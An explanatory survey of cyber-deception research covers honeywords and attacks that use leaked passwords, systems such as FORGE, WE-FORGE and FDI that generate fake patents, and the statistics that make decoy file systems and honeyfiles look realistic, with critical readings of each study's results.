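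A thief's best strategy against this scheme is to go through passwords from most to least likely until he reaches one on the user's list. He will almost certainly reach a weak real password before any honeyword, but may well reach a honeyword before a strong one. The scheme therefore depends on users with strong passwords to expose the thief. Wang and Reiter simulated a thief who knew the personal details of users of a Chinese train-ticketing site and started with the easiest accounts. He could open about 20 percent of the accounts before the chance of detection reached one half. Preventing users from choosing passwords based on their names and birthdays cut this to about 6 percent.

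With stronger passwords from Carnegie Mellon University, the simulated thief was almost certain to set off the alarm on the first account. However, the line the researchers fitted to the data implies that nobody's password is among the first seven million or so guesses. Any real user with a weaker password would be the thief's first target.

### When the user's other passwords have leaked

People reuse passwords, and many of those passwords have leaked from other sites. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, tested what happens when an attacker knows a user's leaked passwords. From a collection of 1.4 billion leaked logins, they assembled the passwords of about 196 million users who had at least two each. They set aside one of a user's passwords as the target, generated 19 honeywords for it, and gave the attacker the user's remaining passwords.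 The attacker used a neural network trained to recognize passwords chosen by the same person, and picked whichever of the 20 candidates was most similar to one of the user's other passwords.

This attacker can recognize the user's style, so honeywords that look nothing like the real password are useless against him. Close imitations are harder to rule out, but anyone who knows the real password can guess them and cause a false alarm. Huang and colleagues measured both risks for more than twenty methods. For false alarms, they assumed a troublemaker who knows the real password and can make 1,000 guesses.

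The method that best concealed the real password used a neural network to imitate how people modify their passwords. The thief still got in undetected 54 percent of the time, compared with an ideal of 5 percent, and the troublemaker caused a false alarm about 89 percent of the time. When a single honeyword was enough to raise the alarm, every method had a false-alarm rate of at least 27 percent. Requiring more honeywords to be entered before raising the alarm could bring false alarms close to zero, but the thief then succeeded more than 81 percent of the time. With 99 honeywords per account instead of 19, the thief's lowest success rate was still 47 percent, and false alarms were more common.

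Much of the thief's success comes from password reuse rather than poor honeywords. For about 43 percent of accounts, one of the candidates exactly matched a password the thief already had, usually because the user had reused it. If he always won on those accounts and guessed blindly on the rest, he would succeed about 46 percent of the time. The best generation method held him to 54 percent, which is close to the lowest rate any generator could achieve. The study included only people with at least two leaked passwords, and honeywords should work better for everyone else.

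Password managers that generate random passwords raise a similar problem. A thief who has seen several of a user's generated passwords may be able to work out her settings, such as 16 characters with no symbols, and discard every honeyword that doesn't fit. The site has only one of her passwords to infer those settings from. This matters mainly for sites that store passwords in a recoverable form, since long random passwords are very hard to crack from a hash.

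### Honeywords from language models

Huang and colleagues also tested a method that uses GPT-3, an early large language model. A program splits the password into meaningful chunks, and the model generates similar passwords from them. The thief succeeded 58 percent of the time, slightly more often than against the best method. On accounts where a candidate exactly matched a leaked password, he succeeded at least 95 percent of the time.

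A newer model than GPT-3 could no doubt write more convincing passwords, but it wouldn't have the user's passwords from other sites either, so an attacker could still spot a candidate that had already leaked. A troublemaker who knows the real password could also give it to the same model and try logging in with the passwords it returns. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) still lists language models among the approaches that researchers need to compare, and calls for honeywords that follow each site's password rules and reflect users' habits, such as their keyboard layout.

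Machine learning has also made attacks stronger. In *Practically Secure Honey Password Vaults*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied decoys for password managers, which keep a user's passwords in a vault that opens with a master password. In this design, a wrong master password opens a believable fake vault, so that a thief can't tell from the vault alone whether he has guessed correctly. Earlier research relied on just 276 real vaults. Cheng and colleagues assembled millions from leaked data and trained text classifiers on them, which told real vaults from decoys with accuracies of about 84 to 96 percent. They also argue that the number of accounts a thief can open by trying passwords online matters more than how well he can tell the vaults apart, which was the focus of earlier work.

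### Flat for whom?

A flatness figure describes a generator and an attacker together. If K stands for everything the attacker knows, his average success rate with one guess is at best

ε(K) = E[ maxⱼ Pr(candidate j is real | list, K) ]

where E is the average over users. For each list, he picks the candidate that is most likely to be real, given what he knows. Learning more can't lower this average, because he can always ignore the new information. The same 19 honeywords might therefore hold a stranger to 5 percent, someone with a list of popular passwords to 30 and someone who knows the user's birthday to 60.

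The extra knowledge can even come from another site's honeywords. Suppose a user has the same password at two sites, both of which change the tail, and a thief steals both files. He finds these candidates for her at one site:

`BG+7q03`, `BG+7m55`, `BG+7y45`

and these at the other:

`BG+7k18`, `BG+7y45`, `BG+7w60`

Each list could be perfectly flat for a thief who had only that one, but a thief with both can find the password, because only `BG+7y45` is on both. Juels and Rivest recommend take-a-tail for this situation. Each site would have given her its own random digits to put at the end of her password, so the thief would learn nothing from one site's list about the digits she uses at the other.

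## Fake patents made by substituting concepts: FORGE and WE-FORGE

Honeywords hide one real password among fakes, and several research groups have tried to protect technical documents the same way. For each real patent or design document, a program writes altered copies and stores them beside it. A thief who takes them all has to work out which one is genuine. The fakes work even if nobody detects the theft, which is useful because victims often learn of a break-in very late. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites research from the security firm Symantec that found an average delay of 312 days in detecting attacks that exploit a previously unknown flaw.

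A fake has to be close enough to the original for an expert to believe it, but different enough that anyone who builds from it will fail. V.S. Subrahmanian, who helped design several of these systems, says in Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better ‘Canary Trap’* (2021) that the documents should be similar enough to be plausible but "sufficiently different to be incorrect". Changing one adjective in a patent probably produces a fake that nobody will spot, but a thief who picks it loses nothing. Changing every second noun makes the fake useless to the thief but also easy to recognize. Fake passwords mostly avoid this problem, since one wrong character makes a password useless.

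### FORGE's graph of concepts

*FORGE* (Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues, 2019) presented the first of these systems, the Fake Online Repository Generation Engine. The engine turns a document into a graph whose nodes are concepts (words or short phrases). *Generating Fake Documents using Probabilistic Logic Graphs* (Han, Molinaro and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of links in this graph. One joins concepts that appear near each other in the text, and the other reflects how much two concepts overlap.

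FORGE treats the two kinds of links as layers of one graph and scores how central each concept is across both. An ordinary centrality score might count a concept's links, so in a pacemaker patent "electrode" would probably score higher than "afternoon". FORGE uses its own scores to choose which concepts to replace, then looks for related ones in an ontology, a formal map of a field's concepts and the relations between them. Finding the best set of fakes is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so FORGE uses shortcuts.

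FORGE hides a code in every version, real or fake, so that the owner can still find the original. Only someone with the owner's secret key can tell from the codes which version is real. The Columbia group's coded PDFs used a similar idea.

The final journal version, *A Fake Online Repository Generation Engine for Cyber Deception* (2021), reports tests with panels of 20 and 10 people and concludes that the fakes are highly believable. But Abdibayev and colleagues found four weaknesses in FORGE. Good ontologies are expensive, and many fields don't have one. FORGE also chooses a concept before checking whether a good replacement exists. It may use the same replacement in every fake, and the fakes may all be very similar.

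### How WE-FORGE chooses its words

Abdibayev and colleagues designed WE-FORGE to fix these problems by replacing the ontology with word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so a program can measure the distance between them.

The system starts with a collection of documents from the same field. Downloading 10,000 computer-science patents took about ten hours, and calculating the embeddings took about 40. WE-FORGE then keeps only the nouns and groups them into 1,000 clusters of words with similar embeddings. Each word in a cluster is a candidate to replace the others.

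These clusters are not very distinct. The researchers chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when clusters overlap. The best score was 0.0124, and it came from the smallest number of clusters they tried, so an even smaller number might have scored better.

To protect a particular document, WE-FORGE scores how important each noun is:

importance = (uses in this document) × log(documents in the collection / documents containing the word)

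A noun scores high if one patent uses it repeatedly and few others contain it, so "method", which appears in nearly every patent, scores low. WE-FORGE sorts the nouns by score into 20 equal bins. In the tests, it replaced only nouns from bins 14 to 19. The researchers skipped the lower bins because they considered those nouns too unimportant, and the top bin because replacing the most important concepts would make the fakes easier to spot.

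The program then chooses the concepts and their replacements together, by minimizing

Σ distance(c, c′) × importance(c) − λ × diversity

where the sum covers every replacement of a concept c with another concept c′ in every fake. This sum keeps the fakes close to the original. On its own, it would be smallest if the program changed nothing, so several constraints force it to make changes:

- Each eligible concept must change in at least a minimum number of fakes (two in the tests).
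- Each fake must change at least a minimum number of concepts (four in the tests).
- The distances between old and new words in each fake must add up to at least a set threshold.
- Only concepts in the chosen bins may change, and each gets at most one replacement per fake.

The diversity term counts how often one fake in a pair replaces a concept and the other doesn't. For example, four fakes form six pairs. If two fakes replace "platinum", four pairs differ on that concept, but if all four replace it, none do. The constant λ sets the term's weight. Adding the term cut the average similarity between fakes from 0.82 to 0.18 in one version of WE-FORGE and from 0.86 to 0.56 in the other.

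### A substitution worked through

Suppose a patent contains the sentence "The catalyst is a thin film of platinum on glass", and only "platinum" and "glass" are in the eligible bins. The numbers here are invented:

| Concept | Importance | Candidates and their distances |
|---|---|---|
| platinum | 4 | palladium 0.2, nickel 0.5, copper 0.8 |
| glass | 3 | ceramic 0.3, plastic 0.7 |

If the distances must add up to at least 0.5 and diversity is ignored, replacing platinum with nickel meets the threshold at a cost of 0.5 × 4, or 2.0. Replacing glass with plastic has a cost of 2.1. Changing both words to their nearest neighbors also meets the threshold, at a cost of only 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 3, or 1.7, so the program writes "The catalyst is a thin film of palladium on ceramic".

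An expert might well believe this sentence, partly because palladium can replace platinum as a catalyst in many reactions. For the same reason, the fake invention might work. The distance measures how similarly people use two words, which is weak evidence of whether a device still works after the swap.

This is the explicit version of WE-FORGE, which chooses exact pairs of concepts and replacements. For a patent with 1,000 concepts and 20 candidates for each, making 100 fakes means considering two million possible replacements. The implicit version instead uses each concept's average distance from its candidates. In the example, both averages are 0.5, so replacing platinum carries a penalty of 2.0 and replacing glass a penalty of 1.5. The program would change only the glass, then pick ceramic or plastic at random.

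Abdibayev and colleagues give two formulas for the random choice, and the formulas favor opposite candidates. The first is

P(c′) = e^distance(c, c′) / Σ e^distance(c, c″)

where the sum runs over all the candidates c″. It favors distant words and would choose plastic about 60 percent of the time. The second,

P(c′) = 1 − distance(c, c′) / Σ distance(c, c″)

favors close words and would choose plastic 30 percent of the time. The second formula isn't even a valid set of probabilities when there are more than two candidates. For platinum's three, it gives 0.87, 0.67 and 0.47, which add up to 2.

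The researchers acknowledge that the first formula may look odd, but argue that the optimization has already favored concepts whose candidates are close on average. The second formula better fits their statement elsewhere that closer words are more likely to be good replacements. They don't explain the contradiction, so it is unclear which formula produced the fakes they tested. The choice directly affects the balance between making a fake believable and making it wrong.

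### Thirteen documents, one of them real

Abdibayev and colleagues tested the system on ten computer-science patents and ten chemistry patents. Each judge saw thirteen versions of a patent, one real and twelve fake, and ranked the three that seemed most likely to be real. For computer science, each version of WE-FORGE supplied six of the fakes. For chemistry, each supplied three and FORGE supplied six. (FORGE couldn't take part in the computer-science test because there was no ontology for the whole field.)

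Ten highly rated workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each set of patents. The researchers promised extra pay to the workers with the best scores. Ten graduate students in computer science also judged the computer-science patents.

They report how often judges chose each type of document. There were several fakes of each type but only one original, so dividing by the number of documents makes the comparison fairer. This table shows the share of first choices that went to the original and to an average fake of each type. With blind guessing, every document would get 7.7 percent.

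| | Original | Implicit WE-FORGE fake | Explicit WE-FORGE fake | FORGE fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, online workers | 23% | 7.5% | 5.3% | – |
| Computer science, graduate students | 31% | 7.0% | 4.5% | – |
| Chemistry, online workers | 12% | 10.7% | 7.0% | 5.8% |

Abdibayev and colleagues conclude that WE-FORGE "successfully deceives adversaries". Most first choices were indeed wrong, but with twelve fakes and one original, most random guesses would be wrong too. The online workers chose a fake computer-science patent 77 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for random guessing. They were therefore much better than chance at recognizing the original, and the protection came more from the number of fakes than from their quality.

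A judge who is right 23 percent of the time does about as well as someone guessing among 4.3 documents (1 / 0.23), one real and the rest perfect fakes. By this measure, twelve WE-FORGE fakes protected the document about as well as three perfect ones would have against the online workers, and about as well as two against the students.

The chemistry result looks better for the defender. Each group made 100 first choices, and a group that was guessing would have about an 8 percent chance of getting 12 or more right. The judges may therefore have been guessing too. However, they were online workers, and nothing suggests they knew much chemistry. Someone who steals chemical designs would presumably show them to a chemist.

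The chemistry test also included WE-FORGE's only direct comparison with FORGE, and the judges clearly preferred WE-FORGE's fakes. But the lineup mixed both kinds of fakes, so if the FORGE fakes were easy to dismiss, the judges had fewer plausible candidates left. Twelve WE-FORGE fakes might have hidden the original better than the mixture.

Judges spent only about a minute on each document. The graduate students took longer than the online workers and were right more often (31 percent versus 23 percent), although the difference could be due to chance. A thief who had spent months getting the documents would probably read them more carefully. Even at the judges' pace, twelve fakes for each of 1,000 stolen documents would add about 200 hours of reading.

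### Filling in blanks

Swapping single nouns often produces odd sentences. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception*. An abstract about reconstructing medical images describes finding "an approximate solution with a sparse representation in the dictionary", where "dictionary" means a collection of image pieces. WE-FORGE changed this to "an approximate strategy with a sparse representation in the sparsity". The phrase "in the sparsity" is nonsense, and "strategy" is too close in meaning to "solution" to mislead anyone.

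Their own system, Fake Document Infilling (FDI), removes whole phrases and has a language model fill in the blanks. It works in four steps:

1. It scores each phrase by how often its words occur and which other words they occur with, and drops the lowest-scoring 40 percent.
2. It sets aside phrases from the title and first sentence, so that the fake stays on the same topic.
3. It blanks out phrases, and sometimes whole sentences, until about 20 percent of the text is missing.
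4. GPT-2, an early language model, fills each blank using the text on both sides.

For the sentence about the dictionary, FDI wrote "a similar estimate for missing patches in the dictionary", which is vague but reads naturally.

The model might restore the original words, so FDI makes them less likely. GPT-2 gives every possible next word a score, and FDI divides the scores of the original words by 1.2 before converting scores into probabilities. A score of 6 becomes 5, which multiplies that word's odds by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. As written, the formula works only for positive scores, because dividing −6 by 1.2 gives −5, which makes the original word more likely.

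Hu and colleagues asked more than 40 computer-science students to pick the real document from a set that also held three fakes, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The students found it 88 percent of the time among WE-FORGE's fakes and still 66 percent of the time among FDI's, which were clearly better. Fakes that GPT-2 wrote from the original's opening did about as well as FDI's, at 67 percent, and did better on news stories.

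Because this test could reward fakes that hardly change anything, the researchers ran a second one, in which students saw the original and rated how much each fake had altered it. They considered the alteration moderate in 61 percent of FDI's fakes, while GPT-2's fakes tended to change too much. A fake can also be easy to recognize and still be too close to the original to protect it. When a simple method made random edits, more than half of its fakes changed too little, but students still found the original 91 percent of the time because the edits damaged the grammar.

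In the students' rankings, moderately altered fakes averaged 2.98 points out of 4, compared with 1.69 for those changed too little and 2.52 for those changed too much. This supports making moderate changes, but the students ranked the fakes by preference, which doesn't show whether the fakes would fool them.

### Expected words and confusing documents

SbFAKE, a later system by Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, chooses words by surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context:

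surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

Suppose a reader who has seen "a thin film of" expects "platinum" and "nickel" next with a probability of 1/64 each, so both have a surprisal of 6 bits. If "marmalade" has a probability of 1/65,536, its surprisal is 16 bits, and it would be a poor replacement for either. Denisenko and colleagues found that replacing words with others of similar surprisal deceived people more, and that SbFAKE's fakes were more convincing than those of earlier systems.

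This resembles the argument about honeywords, where a decoy has to be about as likely as the real password. But surprisal mainly helps with believability. "Nickel" may be as expected as "platinum" whether or not a nickel catalyst would work, so the system still needs another way to ensure that the fake is wrong.

In *Generating Hard to Comprehend Fake Documents for Defensive Cyber Deception* (2018), Karuna, Purohit and colleagues instead wanted fakes that look readable but are hard to understand and contain nothing important, so that the thief wastes effort on them. *Manipulating Comprehensibility of Text* (2019), a thesis from the same project, develops this approach with measures of how well a text's ideas connect and follow one another. A program adds, deletes and shuffles material to make the text harder to follow.

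To test this, the researchers used reading exercises from college aptitude tests. According to a summary in CPS-VO's *Biblio*, an online research bibliography, the number of correct answers to the same questions differed significantly between the original and fake texts. This suggests that the fakes misled or confused readers, but it doesn't show that anyone believed them. If the program had deleted the fact needed to answer a question, even a reader who had spotted the fake would have got that question wrong. A thief may also throw away a document that seems muddled, especially if a clearer version is in the same folder.

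### Figures and equations

FORGE and WE-FORGE change only a document's text. If the text now reads "palladium" but a diagram is still labeled "platinum", a thief can spot the fake without knowing any chemistry. Abdibayev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

Han and colleagues put the text, equations and flowcharts into a single graph so that the program could change a symbol everywhere it appears. Experts can also supply rules, such as that a decision box in a flowchart must have at least two exits. The researchers had to convert the original patents into graphs by hand because reading diagrams automatically was too difficult.

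Their own example shows what such rules can miss. A patent for a network device contains the expression

(vₜ + vᵤ) × sₙ × 100

in which vₜ and vᵤ are amounts of two kinds of network traffic. The fake version is

(uᵣ + vᵤ²) × rₜ + 1000

The program changed sₙ to rₜ in both the text and the equation. This keeps them consistent but doesn't protect the formula, because renaming a symbol leaves the formula the same. Squaring vᵤ does make the formula wrong, but the result adds an amount of traffic to the square of an amount of traffic, which is like adding meters to square meters. An engineer could notice this without knowing anything about the invention.

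Ten people with advanced degrees in computer science each tried to find the original among ten versions of each of ten patents. Their first choice was right 4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and the original was among their top three 16 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent. Random guessing would get four or fewer of 100 first choices right only about 2 percent of the time, so the judges were probably using a clue that misled them. Han and colleagues also suspect that some shared clue guided them. As in the Columbia group's paired test, a score this far below chance is a sign that the fakes were imperfect.

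### Comparing the versions with each other

A thief with a full set of versions can look for the odd one out without judging whether any of them is plausible. Skillicorn, Li and Chen (2018), in *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration*, built one program to make fakes and another to detect the original. They designed the fakes to fool software rather than people. The fakes shared about 70 percent of their words with the original. In one fake, "a small proportion of a population" became "a small extent of a census". When the researchers plotted the documents by word frequency, the original tended to be far from the fakes, because the program had made similar changes in all of them.

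In other sets, the original might be in the middle because every fake is a variation on it. Han and colleagues therefore require every pair of versions, including pairs with the original, to differ by roughly the same amount.

Even that may not be enough if the thief knows how the program works. Kang, Molinaro and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Randomized Generation of Adversary-Aware Fake Knowledge Graphs to Combat Intellectual Property Theft*. They represent a document's content as a knowledge graph, a set of facts such as "Jordan has students from India". Suppose a program makes each fake by adding or deleting exactly one fact, and the thief finds three versions with 10, 11 and 12 facts. The version with 11 must be the original, because turning 10 facts into 12, or 12 into 10, takes at least two changes.

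Their solution first sorts possible versions into groups in which every pair differs by an acceptable amount, then draws the fakes at random from the original's group. Any given set of versions is equally likely whichever member is the original, so even a thief who knows the method learns nothing about which is real by comparing them. As with a randomly chosen honeyword, this guarantee doesn't depend on the fakes being believable, but it doesn't protect against a thief who knows the subject. For example, Kang and colleagues mention that a graph in which Indonesia takes military action against the United States would be easy to reject.

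Ten people with advanced degrees in computer engineering looked for the original in 66 sets of ten graphs. Each set also had three fakes close to the original, three at a middle distance and three far from it. The original received 87 of the 660 first choices, or 13.2 percent, slightly more than the 10 percent expected by chance. A close fake averaged 81 first choices, a middle one 62 and a distant one 48. This is unusually direct evidence that fakes become less believable the further they are from the original, though the graphs had only about ten facts each, far fewer than a patent.

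The tests used different numbers of fakes, so the raw success rates aren't comparable. The last column below compares how often judges chose the original with how often they chose an average fake. A value of 1 would mean they chose both equally often.

| Test | Versions | Chance rate | First choice right | Original compared with an average fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdibayev and colleagues, computer science, online workers | 13 | 7.7% | 23% | 3.6 |
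| Abdibayev and colleagues, computer science, graduate students | 13 | 7.7% | 31% | 5.4 |
| Abdibayev and colleagues, chemistry (with FORGE fakes) | 13 | 7.7% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, WE-FORGE | 4 | 25% | 88% | 22 |
| Hu and colleagues, FDI | 4 | 25% | 66% | 5.8 |
| Han and colleagues | 10 | 10% | 4% | 0.4 |
| Kang and colleagues, knowledge graphs | 10 | 10% | 13.2% | 1.4 |

WE-FORGE did far worse in a competing group's test than in its designers' own tests. The students in the competing group's test compared only four versions of texts a few hundred words long, so they could examine every word. The competing group may also have used settings that changed more of the text. WE-FORGE's designers expect a document's author to review the suggested replacements and correct the bad ones, which would presumably remove phrases like "in the sparsity".

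### What the fakes give away

These tests mostly measured whether people could find the original. No expert checked whether an invention built from one of the fakes would fail. Hu and colleagues came closest, but the students in their test only rated how much the text had changed.

The fakes also contain a lot of true information. WE-FORGE leaves the most important 5 percent of concepts unchanged, and FDI keeps the title and first sentence. A thief who picks a fake still learns what the company is working on and much of how it does it. That may be enough for a competitor choosing a direction, though not for one who needs the exact method.

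A thief may be able to rebuild the original without identifying which file it is. Suppose WE-FORGE makes four fakes and replaces "platinum" in two of them, which is both the minimum in the researchers' settings and the number that maximizes diversity. Three of the thief's five files, including the original, still contain "platinum". Because WE-FORGE swaps one noun for another, the files line up word for word, and a short script could take the most common word at each position. The diversity term makes the fakes less alike, but it also favors leaving the true word in half of them.

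## Decoy file systems and the statistics of file metadata

A thief has to read thirteen versions of a patent to compare them, but he can see each file's name, type, size, owner and dates just by listing the folder. Information about a file, as opposed to its contents, is called metadata. He can also get clues from how deep the folders go and how many files each one holds. Listing a folder doesn't open its files, so it wouldn't set off the monitor in the honeyfile system.

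### Rowe's fake directories

Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, built a fake file system and then wrote a program to detect that it was fake. In *Automatic Detection of Fake File Systems* (2005), he suggests that defenders could use the program to check whether a honeypot is convincing, and that intelligence analysts could use it to judge whether the files on a captured enemy computer are genuine.

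The fake was a website that looked like the directory listings in a Windows command window. Visitors could click down through many levels of folders. Some files showed captioned photographs from the school's web pages, while others gave permission errors or displayed random characters that looked like encrypted text. The intended victims were spies, who might take a permission error as a sign of secrets. Files that wouldn't open also needed no contents. The program was designed to put some folders in the wrong place, so a picture of a weather-satellite system turned up among files about intrusion detection. Rowe hoped that spies, who look for unexpected connections, would imagine one between the two.

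An early version made up file names such as "horcalp" and "qmcb833". One name like that could belong to an operating system file, but a whole folder of them looks odd, so Rowe switched to names from the school's websites.

The program that exposes fakes calculates 28 features of a file system, such as the average length of a file name and the oldest modification date. For each feature, it compares two systems with

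d = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

where m₁ and m₂ are the feature's values on the two systems and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. For example, if file names average 13 characters on one computer and 9 on another, with standard deviations of 4 and 3, then d is 4/5, or 0.8. The overall score is the average size of d across the 28 features.

The fake file system differed from real computers by an average d of 1.59, while two real Windows machines differed from each other by only 0.13. The oldest date was by far the worst match, with a d of 8.35, but the average is still 1.34 without it. The fake also had too many files per folder and too many file names that were English words, though its average file-name length matched perfectly.

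Rowe concludes that the standard deviations and maximums in the fake were generally too small because he had tried too hard to make it look ordinary. But according to the signs in his table, four of the five standard deviations and all five maximums were larger in the fake. That seems more likely, since a program that picks times at random will spread them over the whole day, while most people sleep at night.

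### Ten real computers and two fakes

A follow-up from 2006, Rowe, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Honeypot Counter-Counterdeception*, raised the number of features to 36 and added how much each one varies between folders, for a total of 72 numbers. The variation matters because a computer with exactly 16 files in every folder would look suspicious even if 16 were the right average. Rowe compared ten real computers at the school with two fakes, one with invented names and an improved one with names from real websites. These averages come from the published comparisons:

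| | Average difference from the (other) real computers |
|---|---|
| All ten real computers | 0.75 |
| The most unusual real computer, an old Unix workstation | 0.87 |
| Fake with names from websites | 1.09 or 1.19 |
| Fake with invented names | 1.50 |

(The fake with website names has two averages because the paper prints two different values for each comparison.)

Rowe calls the better fake reasonably typical. He states that the usual difference between real computers is 0.857, with a standard deviation of 0.280, and that the fake is within one standard deviation of this for seven of the ten machines. But the differences in his table average 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.18. By those figures, the fake is within one standard deviation for at most one machine. A rule that flags any computer with an average difference above 1 would have flagged both fakes and no real computers.

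He is probably right that a person browsing the folders wouldn't notice such a small difference. But he also argues that good attackers automate their analysis, and his own program could process about 1,500 folders a minute. The experiment used only two fakes, and real computers from a single school, so it can't show how well the rule would work elsewhere.

File systems that are too similar can also be a warning sign. Two computers may have the same operating system and programs, but they shouldn't have the same personal files. An intruder who finds near-identical user folders on several machines may guess that someone copied a honeypot.

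Rowe also suggests a more direct test. A defender could run a honeypot, count how many attackers give up, remove one suspicious feature and see whether more attackers stay. This would identify the clues that attackers use, which a comparison of 72 averages can't do.

### What real file systems look like

*A Five-Year Study of File-System Metadata*, by Agrawal, Bolosky and colleagues, provides a much larger baseline, using metadata collected from 63,398 file systems on Microsoft employees' Windows computers between 2000 and 2004. Over that period, the average number of files per file system tripled from 30,000 to 90,000, and the average file size grew from 108 to 189 kilobytes.

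The folders changed much less. Each year, about a quarter of them contained no files and about two-thirds had no subfolders. The median folder held two files, but the average was more than ten because a few folders were very large. A fake with about ten files in every folder would match the average but would not resemble a real computer. Files were also smaller deeper in the tree, with the average size falling by a factor of about a hundred between the first and third levels.

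The participants were volunteers at one software company, so these figures would be a poor guide to a law firm's server today. In 2014 Ben Whitham, then a doctoral student at the University of New South Wales, reviewed more than 15 surveys going back to 1977. His paper, *Towards a set of metrics to guide the generation of fake computer file systems*, reports that file sizes and ages varied a good deal with the setting. He considers folder structure the most promising basis for a general model.

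He argues that a fake should match every known characteristic of real systems, because one mismatch could expose it. That is a sensible goal for a designer, but an intruder can't reject every computer with an unusual feature. An intruder who checked 72 independent features and called a computer fake whenever one fell outside the range that contains 95 percent of genuine machines would reject about 97.5 percent of genuine computers (1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 0.975).

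### Growing a tree of folders

Agrawal and colleagues found a simple rule that reproduces the shape of real folder trees. It starts with an empty top folder and adds the others one at a time. The chance that a new folder goes inside an existing folder d is proportional to c(d) + 2, where c(d) is the number of subfolders d already has. Suppose the top folder contains Finance, Legal and Staff, and Finance contains Invoices:

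| Folder | Subfolders, c(d) | c(d) + 2 | Chance of getting the next folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top folder | 3 | 5 | 36% |
| Finance | 1 | 3 | 21% |
| Legal | 0 | 2 | 14% |
| Staff | 0 | 2 | 14% |
| Invoices | 0 | 2 | 14% |

Folders that already have subfolders tend to get more, which produces a few crowded branches and many empty ones. The resulting distribution of folder depths was within about one percentage point of the real one. The researchers don't know why adding 2 works so well.

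Agrawal later used this rule and the Microsoft data in Impressions, a program that generates file systems for testing storage software. It works roughly like this:

1. It grows a folder tree with the rule above.
2. It draws a size for each file. Most sizes come from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. A separate distribution supplies the few files larger than 512 megabytes.
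3. It gives each file a type, with common types appearing as often as they did at Microsoft.
4. It chooses a depth in the tree, taking into account how many files real computers have at each level and how large those files are.
5. It chooses a folder at that level.

The user can also specify the total disk space. If the file sizes don't add up to it, Impressions draws extra files and looks for a combination with the right total that still follows the size distribution. In tests, the main distributions were within about six percentage points of the measured ones.

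Impressions makes data for testing software and was not designed to fool people. It names files and folders by numbering them in sequence, which an intruder would notice in the first directory listing. But it shows how much of a file system a program can reproduce without using anyone's private documents.

### Right columns, wrong rows

Matching each feature separately isn't enough. Suppose a generator learns from three real files and gives its fakes the same names, sizes and dates, but shuffles the sizes and dates:

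| File name | Real size | Real creation date | Fake size | Fake creation date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-hands-2024-06-18.mp4 | 640 MB | June 18, 2024 | 1 KB | March 12, 2024 |
| minutes-2024-03-12.docx | 38 KB | March 12, 2024 | 640 MB | September 2, 2024 |
| todo.txt | 1 KB | September 2, 2024 | 38 KB | June 18, 2024 |

Every column contains exactly the right values, so a program that checks one feature at a time finds nothing wrong. But the first row describes a one-kilobyte video of a meeting that was still three months away.

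Rowe's fake had the same problem. In a listing he published, a file named for an announcement on April 2, 2002 is dated August 1999, and a folder called "Summer2002" is dated February 00, 1993. A language model simulating a command line can make similar mistakes if it invents each listing separately.

On Windows, a file's modification date is often earlier than its creation date, because copying a file gives the copy a new creation date but keeps the original's modification date. Agrawal and colleagues found this pattern in 66 percent of the files on an average file system at the start of their study and 76 percent at the end. A generator that always dated creation before modification would therefore make its fakes less realistic.

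Whitham cites research by Rowe and Simson Garfinkel which found that files copied together often have creation times within a minute of each other. So a batch of decoys with the same creation minute is suspicious only if the real files beside them have other creation times. If someone copied the whole folder from an old computer, the decoys should have the same creation minute as the real files.

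Whitham suggests another check, comparing the files' timestamps with the owner's working hours, which for a business might be 7:30 a.m. to 7:30 p.m., Monday to Friday. That is 60 of the week's 168 hours, so a generator that picked times at random would put about 64 percent of its files outside them.

An office document may also store dates and names inside the file, including its author, the organization, the name of the computer and earlier revisions. MITRE's *Decoy File*, an entry in a catalog of defensive techniques, notes that defenders may change a decoy's dates, size or owner to make it more credible. Changing the file system date is easy, but a decoy dated 2023 will still look wrong if its internal metadata names an author who joined the company in 2025.

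A more reliable way to keep dates consistent would be to simulate the events that produced them. In *File System Aging*, Smith and Seltzer (1997) "aged" a file system for performance tests by replaying months or years of realistic activity, because an empty disk behaves differently from one that people have used for a long time. A decoy generator could similarly set a simulated clock to January, create some meeting notes, edit them in February and copy the folder to a new computer in March. The dates would then agree because they came from the same sequence of events. The defender would still have to write a plausible history, and an insider might compare it with real emails or backups.

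### Files that fit in with their neighbors

Most defenders need only a few fake files that fit into a real computer, not an entire fake one, and the surrounding files are a good source of material. *Honeyfile Camouflage* (Timmer, Liebowitz and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the requirements Whitham set out in another paper for generating honeyfiles automatically. The files should be enticing and realistic, adapt to their surroundings, and cause users little disruption. The method should produce enough files to protect a large system, and the files should share no feature that identifies them. Most of this resembles the Columbia list, but Whitham adds that the files should expose as little sensitive or copyrighted material as possible.

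*Automating the Generation of Enticing Text Content for High-Interaction Honeyfiles* (Whitham, 2017) presents four ways to generate text for decoy files. Each picks a real document from the target folder as a template, then moves its words around or replaces them with words of the same grammatical type. The replacements come from n-grams (short sequences of words) collected from that folder and the files around it. A template sentence such as "The committee approved the budget for the pump station" might become "The board reviewed the contract for the treatment plant".

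Whitham reports that the new designs successfully imitated the target folder and brought in little material from elsewhere. This should help a decoy appear in the same searches as the documents it protects. But the words from nearby files that make a decoy fit in are also the words most likely to reveal something private. For example, if "treatment plant" refers to a secret project in the next folder, a decoy that uses the phrase could disclose the project.

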